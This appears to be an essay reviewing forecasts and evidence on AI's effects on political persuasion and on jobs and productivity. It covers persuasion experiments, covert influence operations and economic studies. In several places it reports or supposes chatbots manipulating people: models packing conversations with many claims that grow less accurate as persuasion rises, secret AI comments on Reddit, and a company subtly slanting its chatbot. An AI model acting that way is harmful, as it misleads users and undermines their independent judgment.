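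| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.5 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 points |
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 points |
| Tailoring the conversation to the person | 0.4 points |

These results count against two common fears, about tailored messages and larger models. Tailoring, a central part of the 2023 forecast, added very little. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gap in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o, which probably took similar amounts of compute, was larger than the gain expected from a hundredfold increase in compute. Training specifically for persuasion made a model with only 8 billion parameters as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so the largest companies would not have a monopoly on persuasive AI.

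The models persuaded mainly by giving people a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim went with a further shift of about 0.3 points. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, too many for a person to check in a nine-minute chat. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and a vote on psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. In the American election experiment, over 2,300 participants talked for about six minutes to a bot supporting Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that a bot had little effect on people who already supported its candidate, but moved opponents by up to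 almost four points out of 100. Across all the experiments, about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. The Science commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* notes that a model became much less persuasive when the researchers told it not to use factual claims.

Two large studies covering different issues and countries therefore found that conversation persuades people, that much of the effect comes from facts, and that about a third of it lasts. Earlier results were less clear. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored messages nor conversations were clearly more persuasive than one generic message. The tailoring result is consistent with the small effect in the British study. The two studies differ on conversation, perhaps because a difference of about three points is hard to detect without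 a very large sample. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) found that people rated messages matching their political ideology as more persuasive, but people can call a message persuasive without changing their minds.

A chatbot's persuasiveness also depends partly on whether people trust it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a 2026 study, ChatGPT tried to correct Americans' misconceptions about economics over three rounds of conversation. Warning participants that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by about 28%. A party can therefore make a chatbot somewhat less persuasive by convincing its voters to distrust it.

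### From willing participants to ordinary voters

Participants in these studies had agreed to take part and were paid for their attention. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects found in the election experiments may differ in real political environments. Participants in those experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but they changed their minds anyway. This is a problem for Zhang's argument, because awareness may protect people against a forged photograph but protects them much less against a list of plausible facts.

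Outside a study, the main difficulty is getting people to talk to a political chatbot. If a campaign got 1% of voters to have a conversation as effective as those in the British study, and 4 points of the effect lasted, average opinion across the electorate would move by 0.04 points. To have a large effect, a campaign needs either an enormous audience or a chatbot that people already use for other things.

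Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) took the cost of reaching people into account in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. In their experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements, whereas those tested by Lin and colleagues did better than video advertisements typically do. Using simulations, Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they judged the ordinary methods much easier to expand, which suggests that the main obstacle for chatbots is now reaching voters.

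The closest thing to a test in ordinary use took place on Change My View, a Reddit forum where researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments over several months in 2024 and 2025. In their draft results, these comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones did. The forum's moderators protested, and the researchers decided not to publish. The test was more realistic than a survey because people didn't know they were reading a machine's arguments. But the forum's users were unusually willing to be persuaded, since they post their opinions there so that others will challenge them.

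### The 2024 elections and after

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and many people expected AI to disrupt them. That May, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert operations, from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, that had used its models for tasks such as writing comments and translating articles. It rated their reach on a six-step scale, and none got above the second step, where a campaign posts on several platforms but real communities don't pick it up. By October it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations of various kinds that year, and it said none of the election-related ones had attracted viral engagement or a lasting audience.

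Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections in 2024. American intelligence agencies said in September 2024 that AI was helping foreign propagandists work faster but was "not yet a revolutionary influence tool". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 reported uses of AI in elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Most of these cases, however, were images, audio or video, which are easier to notice than a machine-written paragraph.

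The best evidence from a real propaganda campaign concerns DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia. Morgan Wack and colleagues compared its articles from before and after it began using OpenAI's models in 2023. The site published more and covered a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment the new articles were about as persuasive as the old ones. The models had made articles easier to produce, as forecast, but the study doesn't show whether the site changed more people's minds.

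Later reports describe more ambitious projects. In 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University published documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, that described profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and online personas run by AI. The documents contain little evidence about whether the personas influenced anyone. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. An AI company can see only how people use its own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded the same month that real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not widespread.

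### Were the fears overblown?

*Misinformation reloaded?*, a 2023 article by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, argued before the 2024 elections that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation were overblown. It gave three reasons. First, there was already far more misinformation than anyone could read, and most of it reached a small group of people who wanted it, so adding more would change little. Second, propagandists could already make convincing fakes and often didn't bother, because their audience didn't demand quality. Third, tailored messages have only small effects, and a language model does not solve the problem of getting them to the right people.

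The evidence since then mostly supports them. Known operations produced more text without finding larger audiences, and the gain from tailoring was small. Their argument is weaker for chatbots that people choose to consult. More than a billion people use AI models every week, so the company behind a popular one already has a large audience. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, worry that these models' claims are not always accurate, especially when they argue for right-wing positions.

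Critics of the reassuring view also reply that successful operations are hard to see. Suppose investigators catch 60% of 90 clumsy, failed operations but only 10% of ten skilful, successful ones. They will publish 54 failures and one success, so successes will seem to make up about 2% of operations when the true share is 10%. Public reports on the operations that companies have caught can't settle how often operations succeed. But a campaign that changed the opinions of millions of people would probably leave some trace in polls or on the platforms, and anyone could use the same reply to defend almost any claim about hidden influence.

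Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is the clearest example of this fear. In this otherwise rather accurate scenario, AI propaganda and AI censorship grew rapidly from 2024 to 2026, until liberals and conservatives in the West used entirely separate websites and software. In his 2026 interview with Collier, Kokotajlo agreed that this had mostly not happened. He usually explains this by saying that governments, companies and political parties were slower to use AI for these purposes than he had feared, but he is no longer sure that this is true.

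He offered a second explanation, which has little to do with AI. He had assumed that a political trend would continue, but it soon reversed. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be using their moderation rules to favour the left, and he expected them to automate this, which would provoke conservatives into building their own internet. Instead, the companies largely stopped, and some moved towards Trump. Platforms with a clear political leaning, such as Truth Social and Bluesky, did appear, but this didn't require AI.

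Kokotajlo still has "huge error bars" on the size of the effect. He thinks it could be as large as he predicted without anyone realising, or it could be negligible. The people who run networks of fake accounts would know, but they don't publish their results. Collier added that the platforms probably have data they don't share. A company that subtly slanted its chatbot would also be hard to catch, because the slant might show only in its effect on users over many conversations. He doesn't think companies are doing this, partly because nobody has blown the whistle and partly because they would need a way to measure whether users were changing their minds.

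His uncertainty is reasonable for hidden persuasion but not for the whole forecast, because a division of the internet into separate political systems would be visible to everyone, and it didn't happen. His own habits are a more convincing example. He reads Reddit and Twitter comments to find out what ordinary people think, even though he knows that bots could have written them. Fake comments can work just by making an opinion look common, without changing anyone's mind on the issue itself, and the persuasion experiments don't measure that effect.

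## Effects on jobs and economic output

In October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss what GPT-3 might do to society, but they had little to say about the economy. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, the summary by Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021), gives the subject one paragraph. Participants noted that jobs involving text range from creative writing, which many people enjoy, to moderating violent content, which can be traumatic, so they asked which jobs models should take over as well as which they could. One participant expected bad results if companies alone decided. Another suggested giving organisations in many sectors access to the model, because what they did with it would be an early sign of wider changes. *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI* (Lynch,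 2021), Stanford's account of the meeting, calls the economic effects "unknown". Nobody could estimate the total effect because nobody could list everything GPT-3 might be used for.

### Whether a high score is enough

In a more specific forecast from the same year, Lukas Finnveden predicted that near-maximum benchmark scores would let a model take over much customer service and routine research assistance. A researcher in natural language processing replied that other things might matter more than the scores. Employees often have to justify their decisions by the organisation's rules and answer for their mistakes. When a machine does the job, all the responsibility falls on whoever built or runs it, and they may insist on far fewer mistakes than they would accept from an employee. Connecting a model to ordinary software also requires very high reliability, because one wrong step can ruin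 everything that depends on it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake only 61% of the time.

The researcher's main example was journalism. GPT-3 could write something that looked like a news article, but a reporter also decides what is news, chooses whom to ask and honours agreements with sources. In customer service, the problem was that a company has to write down its refund rules precisely and give a model access to its computer systems before the model can handle refunds. Once the company has done that, it could use a form on its website instead of the model.

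Finnveden agreed about journalism, and thought that even a million times GPT-3's compute would not be enough to automate such jobs. But he doubted that most work needs extreme reliability. Someone who orders something cheap every day would get the wrong item only a few times a year if the model failed 1% of the time, and people happily use spell-checkers that fail more often. Society had also automated a lot with machines that can't be held responsible for anything. He expected that connecting models to software would take less than a year of engineering once they could handle ordinary language. At worst, a model could use the same screens as a person.

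He was right about the screens, since GPT models can now operate a computer. Reliability also turned out to matter less than the researcher feared, at least for small jobs. The economist Anton Korinek (2023), in *Language Models and Cognitive Automation for Economic Research*, tried a version of GPT-3 on 25 kinds of research work. He writes that he would never hire an assistant who made basic logical errors with great confidence, yet he found a model that did so useful. It answered at once, so he could give it tasks too small to be worth explaining to a person, and he checked the results himself. The point about responsibility has held up better, since it is still unclear when an agent's actions legally bind a company.

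### What exposure measures

By 2023 researchers could at least estimate which work the models might speed up. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known estimate. The second "GPTs" in the title stands for general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

They used O*NET, an American database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. People labelled the tasks or the activities that make them up, and GPT-4 separately labelled the tasks. There were three main labels:

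- E1: a chatbot alone could at least halve the time the task takes, at the same quality.
- E2: a chatbot alone could not do this, but software built around it could.
- E0: neither could.

An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks with each label. For example, O*NET OnLine's *Interpreters and Translators* lists 17 tasks. The published scores are consistent with 13 of these being labelled E1, two E2 and two E0. Rewriting a legal document in another language is presumably one of the E1 tasks, and travelling with tourists is presumably one of the E0 tasks, which a model can't speed up.

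| Measure | Formula | Interpreters and translators | Average occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, chatbot alone | E1 | 13/17 = 76.5% | 14% |
| β, main measure | E1 + ½ × E2 | 14/17 = 82.4% | 30% |
| ζ, chatbot and all possible software | E1 + E2 | 15/17 = 88.2% | 46% |

This measure of exposure gives half weight to tasks that a chatbot could speed up only with additional software, because somebody still has to invest in that software. By this measure, 80% of American workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. The 19% figure depends almost entirely on software that mostly didn't exist in 2023. It would be 3% if only tasks that a chatbot could speed up by itself counted, and 49% if tasks that need additional software counted fully.

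The labels are also questionable. The people who assigned them knew language models well but had not done most of the jobs. Their judgements agreed fairly well with GPT-4's on total exposure, but the correlation was only 0.22 on what a chatbot alone could speed up. Weighting every task equally also gave barbers fairly high exposure, presumably because their paperwork counted as much as cutting hair.

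High exposure doesn't have to mean fewer jobs, and Eloundou and colleagues avoided predicting either job losses or the speed of adoption. Suppose translators spend 80% of their time on tasks that a model makes twice as fast. Each translation takes 60% as long as before. If the lower price leads customers to order two thirds more translations, translators have as much work as before. If customers order only 20% more, the work shrinks by 28%, even though the occupation's exposure is the same.

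To predict the effect on jobs, forecasters need to know how much more people will buy if AI lowers prices, which a list of tasks doesn't show. They also need to know what happens to the tasks AI doesn't take over. A court may insist on a human interpreter however good the model is, and a tourist who translates with a phone may never have hired an interpreter.

### How much time people save

Researchers can use experiments to measure how much time AI saves instead of assuming that it halves the time a task takes. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases and short reports, and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those who did took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. The people whose writing was weakest without ChatGPT gained the most.

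The effect was smaller in customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 support agents at a software company that was gradually introducing an assistant based on GPT-3. It suggested replies, which the agents could use or ignore. Agents with the assistant solved 14% more problems per hour. The least experienced agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly improved, perhaps because the assistant was trained on conversations like theirs.

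A model can also make work worse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and gave some of them GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, the consultants who had it worked about 25% faster and produced better results. On a business problem chosen to be just beyond the model's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than consultants without it.

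All of these studies measured particular tasks, and an employee who saves an hour on one task may use that hour in many ways. In a later experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, a randomly selected group received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. Those who used it spent two hours less on email each week, but the researchers found no change in the amount or kind of work they did. Some of the benefit came as less work in the evenings, which is good for the workers but doesn't increase a company's output.

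People can misjudge how much time AI tools save them. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, some with AI tools and some without. The programmers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they actually took 19% longer when using them. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown itself is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is a reason to be careful with surveys of productivity.

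### From tasks to the whole economy

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used exposure estimates and two of these experiments to calculate the effect on the whole economy. He first circulated the calculation in 2024 and published it as Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. If a task makes up 5% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.5% fewer resources, so its productivity rises by about 0.5%. In general, for small changes:

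productivity gain = share of output from affected tasks × average cost saving

Acemoglu started with exposed tasks that account for about 20% of output. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years, or 4.6% of output. He put the saving in labour costs at 27%, halfway between the 40% from the writing experiment and the 14% from customer support. Labour makes up about 53% of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.3%. Multiplying this by 4.6% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. He thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments had used tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success.

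With the same formula and other inputs, almost any forecast is possible:

| What changes | Output exposed | Share used | Labour saving | Labour's share of costs | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53% | 0.66% |
| More tasks exposed | 50% | 23% | 27% | 53% | 1.6% |
| AI pays for all exposed tasks | 20% | 100% | 27% | 53% | 2.9% |
| Larger labour saving | 20% | 23% | 50% | 53% | 1.2% |
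| The same saving on all costs | 20% | 23% | 27% | 100% | 1.2% |
| First three changes together | 50% | 100% | 50% | 53% | 13% |

A gain of 13% over ten years is about 1.25% a year. This is almost 20 times Acemoglu's figure, though no single change raises the result fivefold or more.

His most doubtful input is probably the 23%. It comes from a study of computer vision, which often needs a separate system for each workplace. A bakery that wants a camera to spot bad loaves may have to pay for training on its own bread, whereas the same language model can serve a bakery, a law firm and a school. The 27% also seems dated, since both experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) used Acemoglu's framework with more recent evidence and a wider range of occupations. It projected a gain of about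 1.5% by 2035, more than twice his estimate but still small.

Goldman Sachs had published a far larger estimate in March 2023. The bank's economists Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues calculated that AI could automate a quarter of current work tasks, not far from Acemoglu's 20%. But they expected it to raise annual growth in American labour productivity by about 1.5 percentage points for ten years, which would leave productivity 16% higher than otherwise. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so it can also rise when workers get more equipment, but this explains only part of the difference between the two estimates.

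"The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth" (Goldman Sachs, 2023) forecasts a productivity gain that depends mostly on assumptions about how AI would be used. Goldman Sachs assumed that jobs with at least half of their work exposed to AI, 7% of employment, were likely to be replaced. It expected most of those workers to find slightly less productive jobs. Another 63% of workers would keep their jobs and become more productive. Goldman Sachs based the size of that gain on studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, where productivity typically grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster. This figure could easily be too high, because early adopters may be well-run firms that would have grown quickly anyway.

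Hatzius and colleagues also found that the gain depends heavily on what AI can do. They estimated 0.3 points a year if AI could only do work like skimming a short article for the main point, and 2.9 points if it could analyse the cost of medical care across all American hospitals. The models of late 2026 are surely closer to the second. A forecaster who had known this in 2023 would have raised the estimate, but the gain has still not arrived.

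Many people who repeated the 1.5-point forecast left out its timing. The ten years were to begin once about half of firms had adopted AI, a level that the electric motor and the personal computer took around 20 years to reach. AI adoption is still about halfway to that level according to US Census Bureau figures, but well past it according to some surveys of executives. Later, Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* forecast that AI would add only 0.4 points to American growth by 2034.

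Critics of Acemoglu say he left out the largest effect. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that if AI lets more fields make advances with computers instead of people, it could double the rate of productivity growth, whereas Acemoglu counts only savings on existing tasks. His formula leaves out the gains from inventions such as a new drug or a better battery. AI's results in mathematics since 2025 make this objection stronger than it was in 2024, but new knowledge raises output only after somebody turns it into something people can buy. That could easily take longer than the decade Acemoglu's estimate covers.

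### What has happened to jobs

The clearest sign of an effect on employment is among young workers in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied payroll records from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. They sorted occupations by exposure, partly using the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, and compared employment by age since ChatGPT's release. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. There was no such fall among older people in the same occupations. The comparison accounted for changes that affected a whole firm, so firm-wide job cuts due to higher borrowing costs, for example, would not explain the result.

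In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the records to June. The gap for young workers had widened steadily, and their employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. They still found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

The 19% gap compares employment in more and less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that one in five of these young people lost a job. It could arise if employment grew by 23% in less exposed occupations and stayed the same in exposed ones. Firms can produce such a gap without dismissing anybody, by not replacing junior staff who leave or get promoted.

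One explanation for the difference between age groups is that models learn mostly from written material, which is also what formal education teaches. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes Brynjolfsson and colleagues' suggestion that AI may be worse at replacing the "tips and tricks" people pick up on the job. He also notes that entry-level employment fell where people mostly use AI to automate work, but grew where they mostly use it to help them learn or do the work better. Interest rates alone would not easily explain that difference.

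AI may still not be the whole cause. Technology firms hired many junior programmers during the pandemic, and some may have cut these jobs in particular once demand fell. Controlling for firm-wide changes would not remove that effect. The evidence also changed so quickly in 2025 that the journalist Derek Thompson, who had followed it closely, was considering changing his mind yet again, as he explained in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People Just Got Stronger*. But a correction after the pandemic should have faded by 2026, and the gap kept growing instead, so AI is the more likely explanation for at least part of it.

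Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2023 and 2024. They asked whether the workers used chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it, then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Most employers encouraged chatbot use by then, and workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time. But the researchers found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

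These results conflict less than they appear to. The Danish study covers a period before coding agents were widely used, and the American gap has become most visible since then. The Danish study also followed people who had jobs, so graduates no firm had hired would not appear among its chatbot users. And it compared workers and workplaces that used chatbots with those that didn't. If cheaper text reduced demand for all copywriters equally, including those who never used a chatbot, this comparison would not show the decline.

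The American study has the opposite weakness. It compares occupations, so it can detect a fall in demand that affects every firm, but anything else that has hurt junior programmers since 2022 can look like an effect of AI. Denmark also has different hiring rules and technology firms. A good test would be to use the American method to follow young Danish job seekers through 2026.

### Leaders' predictions and the economy in 2026

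The best-known prediction about jobs comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, which means between May 2026 and May 2030. Nothing close to either outcome had happened by May 2026.

His unemployment prediction would require much broader job losses than his prediction about entry-level office jobs. If the gap for young workers in exposed occupations kept widening by six points a year, as it seems to have done between 2025 and 2026, it would reach a little over 40% by the spring of 2030. That is not far from half, although a relative gap is not the same as eliminated jobs, and two readings are a poor basis for a trend. If entry-level office jobs make up a tenth of all employment, losing half of them would raise unemployment by only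 about five points, even if nobody who would have held one found other work. For unemployment to reach 20%, the losses would have to spread to experienced workers, who so far show no such effect.

In 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that AI and automation could replace 30% of the company's roughly 26,000 back-office jobs within five years. In February 2026 Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that AI would fully automate most tasks done by people who work at a computer within 12 to 18 months. His deadline falls in August 2027, so his prediction will be one of the first of these that people can check against the current generation of models. It will be hard to judge unless someone decides beforehand whether "automate" means that AI could do the tasks or that it actually does them.

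All these people sell AI, and claiming that a product can replace half the office staff is good advertising. The claim also invites regulation and public anger, so their interests may not push them only towards exaggeration. They have predicted what models will be able to do more accurately than most forecasters have. They have no similar record of predicting employment, which depends on thousands of firms they don't run.

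In his October 2026 review, Todd writes that he and most others on the LEAP panel had predicted no large effects on GDP or employment by then, and that there have been none. The same forecasters badly underestimated progress in mathematics. They may have understood the economy better than the technology. Or they may have been right because two errors cancelled out: they expected weaker models, but perhaps also expected firms to do more with a model of any given ability.

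AI already affects GDP in another way, because building data centres counts as investment. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computers and software accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025, although this investment made up only about 4% of the economy. That figure overstates the contribution, since the country imports much of the equipment and imports don't count towards GDP. More importantly, it measures what companies spend in the hope that AI will be useful. GDP would at first rise by much the same amount even if all the data centres turned out to be a waste of money.

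Even a real benefit from using AI would have been hard to see in productivity statistics in 2025. The share of American work hours assisted by AI rose by 1.6 percentage points between November 2024 and the end of 2025. If each additional hour was 25% more productive, productivity in the whole economy rose by 0.4%. Productivity ordinarily fluctuates by more than that from year to year, and statisticians often revise the figures later. If the assisted share reached 30% of hours with the same benefit per hour, the total gain would be 7.5%, which should be visible even in poor data. The lack of a visible effect so far is therefore good evidence that the current effect is not large, but weak evidence about the effect in 2030.

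### Whether institutions set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think that such delays are normal and will continue. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep growing fast. But they expect people and organisations to adapt much more slowly than models improve, and they think the pace of adaptation will determine when the effects arrive. They add that models are improving far faster at work that a program can check than at open-ended work, which makes up much of what organisations do. They therefore want governments and other institutions to begin reforming themselves now.

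Kapoor and Narayanan used electricity as an example in an earlier essay. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, because every machine still took its power from one central shaft and had to stand near it. The large gains came decades later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the whole factory around the flow of work. Managers had to learn how to do this, and many waited until they needed a new building anyway. An insurance company that adds a chatbot to a process designed for paper forms may be at the same stage. The company has to change who approves a claim, what it promises in its contracts and how it trains new staff, and improving the chatbot does not make those changes.

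However, better models can shorten this delay if they can do a whole job. A firm can hire a remote worker without redesigning its offices, by giving the person an account, some documents and a manager. An agent that can read the same documents and use the same programs could start in the same way. Finnveden gave this answer in 2020 to the objection about software. Unlike electric motors, agents can also do some of the adapting, for instance by writing the programs that connect old systems. Eloundou and colleagues suggested in 2023 that models might at some point begin to build the tools that make them more useful.

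Firms that can't change may also lose their customers to new firms. If three people with agents can do the bookkeeping of a firm of 30, it doesn't matter much that the larger firm takes ten years to reorganise. This argument has some support from the speed of adoption so far, with AI companies' revenue growing several times over in a single year, and from agents' rapid improvement on real freelance projects. But even the best agent still fails at more than half of those projects, and they are already separate from the rest of a business, which an employee's job usually isn't.

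Both arguments apply better to some occupations than to others. A new firm can start competing with bookkeepers immediately, but it needs a licence to open a hospital or represent clients in court, and the law determines who may hold one. Even an agent that never made a mistake would have to wait for the rules to change. No such rules apply to translating instruction manuals or writing product descriptions, so the delay there could be very short.

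The figures for 2026 fit both views, because both allow for a period in which models improve and the economy hardly changes. Their predictions differ about what should come next:

| What to measure | If institutions set the pace | If agents can take over whole jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Time between an agent passing a realistic test of some job and firms using it for that job | Stays at many years | Shrinks with each generation of models |
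| Output per employee in new firms compared with old ones in the same trade | Similar, because both face the same customers and rules | Much higher in new firms, which take a growing share of sales |
| Employment of experienced workers in exposed jobs | Changes slowly | Begins to fall as it has for the young |
| Agents' work that no person checks | Remains a small share | Grows quickly |

The monthly figures in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* already cover the third row, since they track employment by age and exposure to AI. A gap that reached people in their forties would be difficult to explain by a shortage of entry-level openings. For the second row, tax records of new firms would be better evidence than surveys of AI use. Comparing occupations with similar exposure but different rules would also help. If employment fell among bookkeepers but not among equally exposed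 workers who need a licence, the models would be good enough and licensing rules would be limiting their use. If employment fell in neither group, the cause could be organisations that are slow to change or models that still can't do the whole job, and only a trial of agents in real firms could show which.
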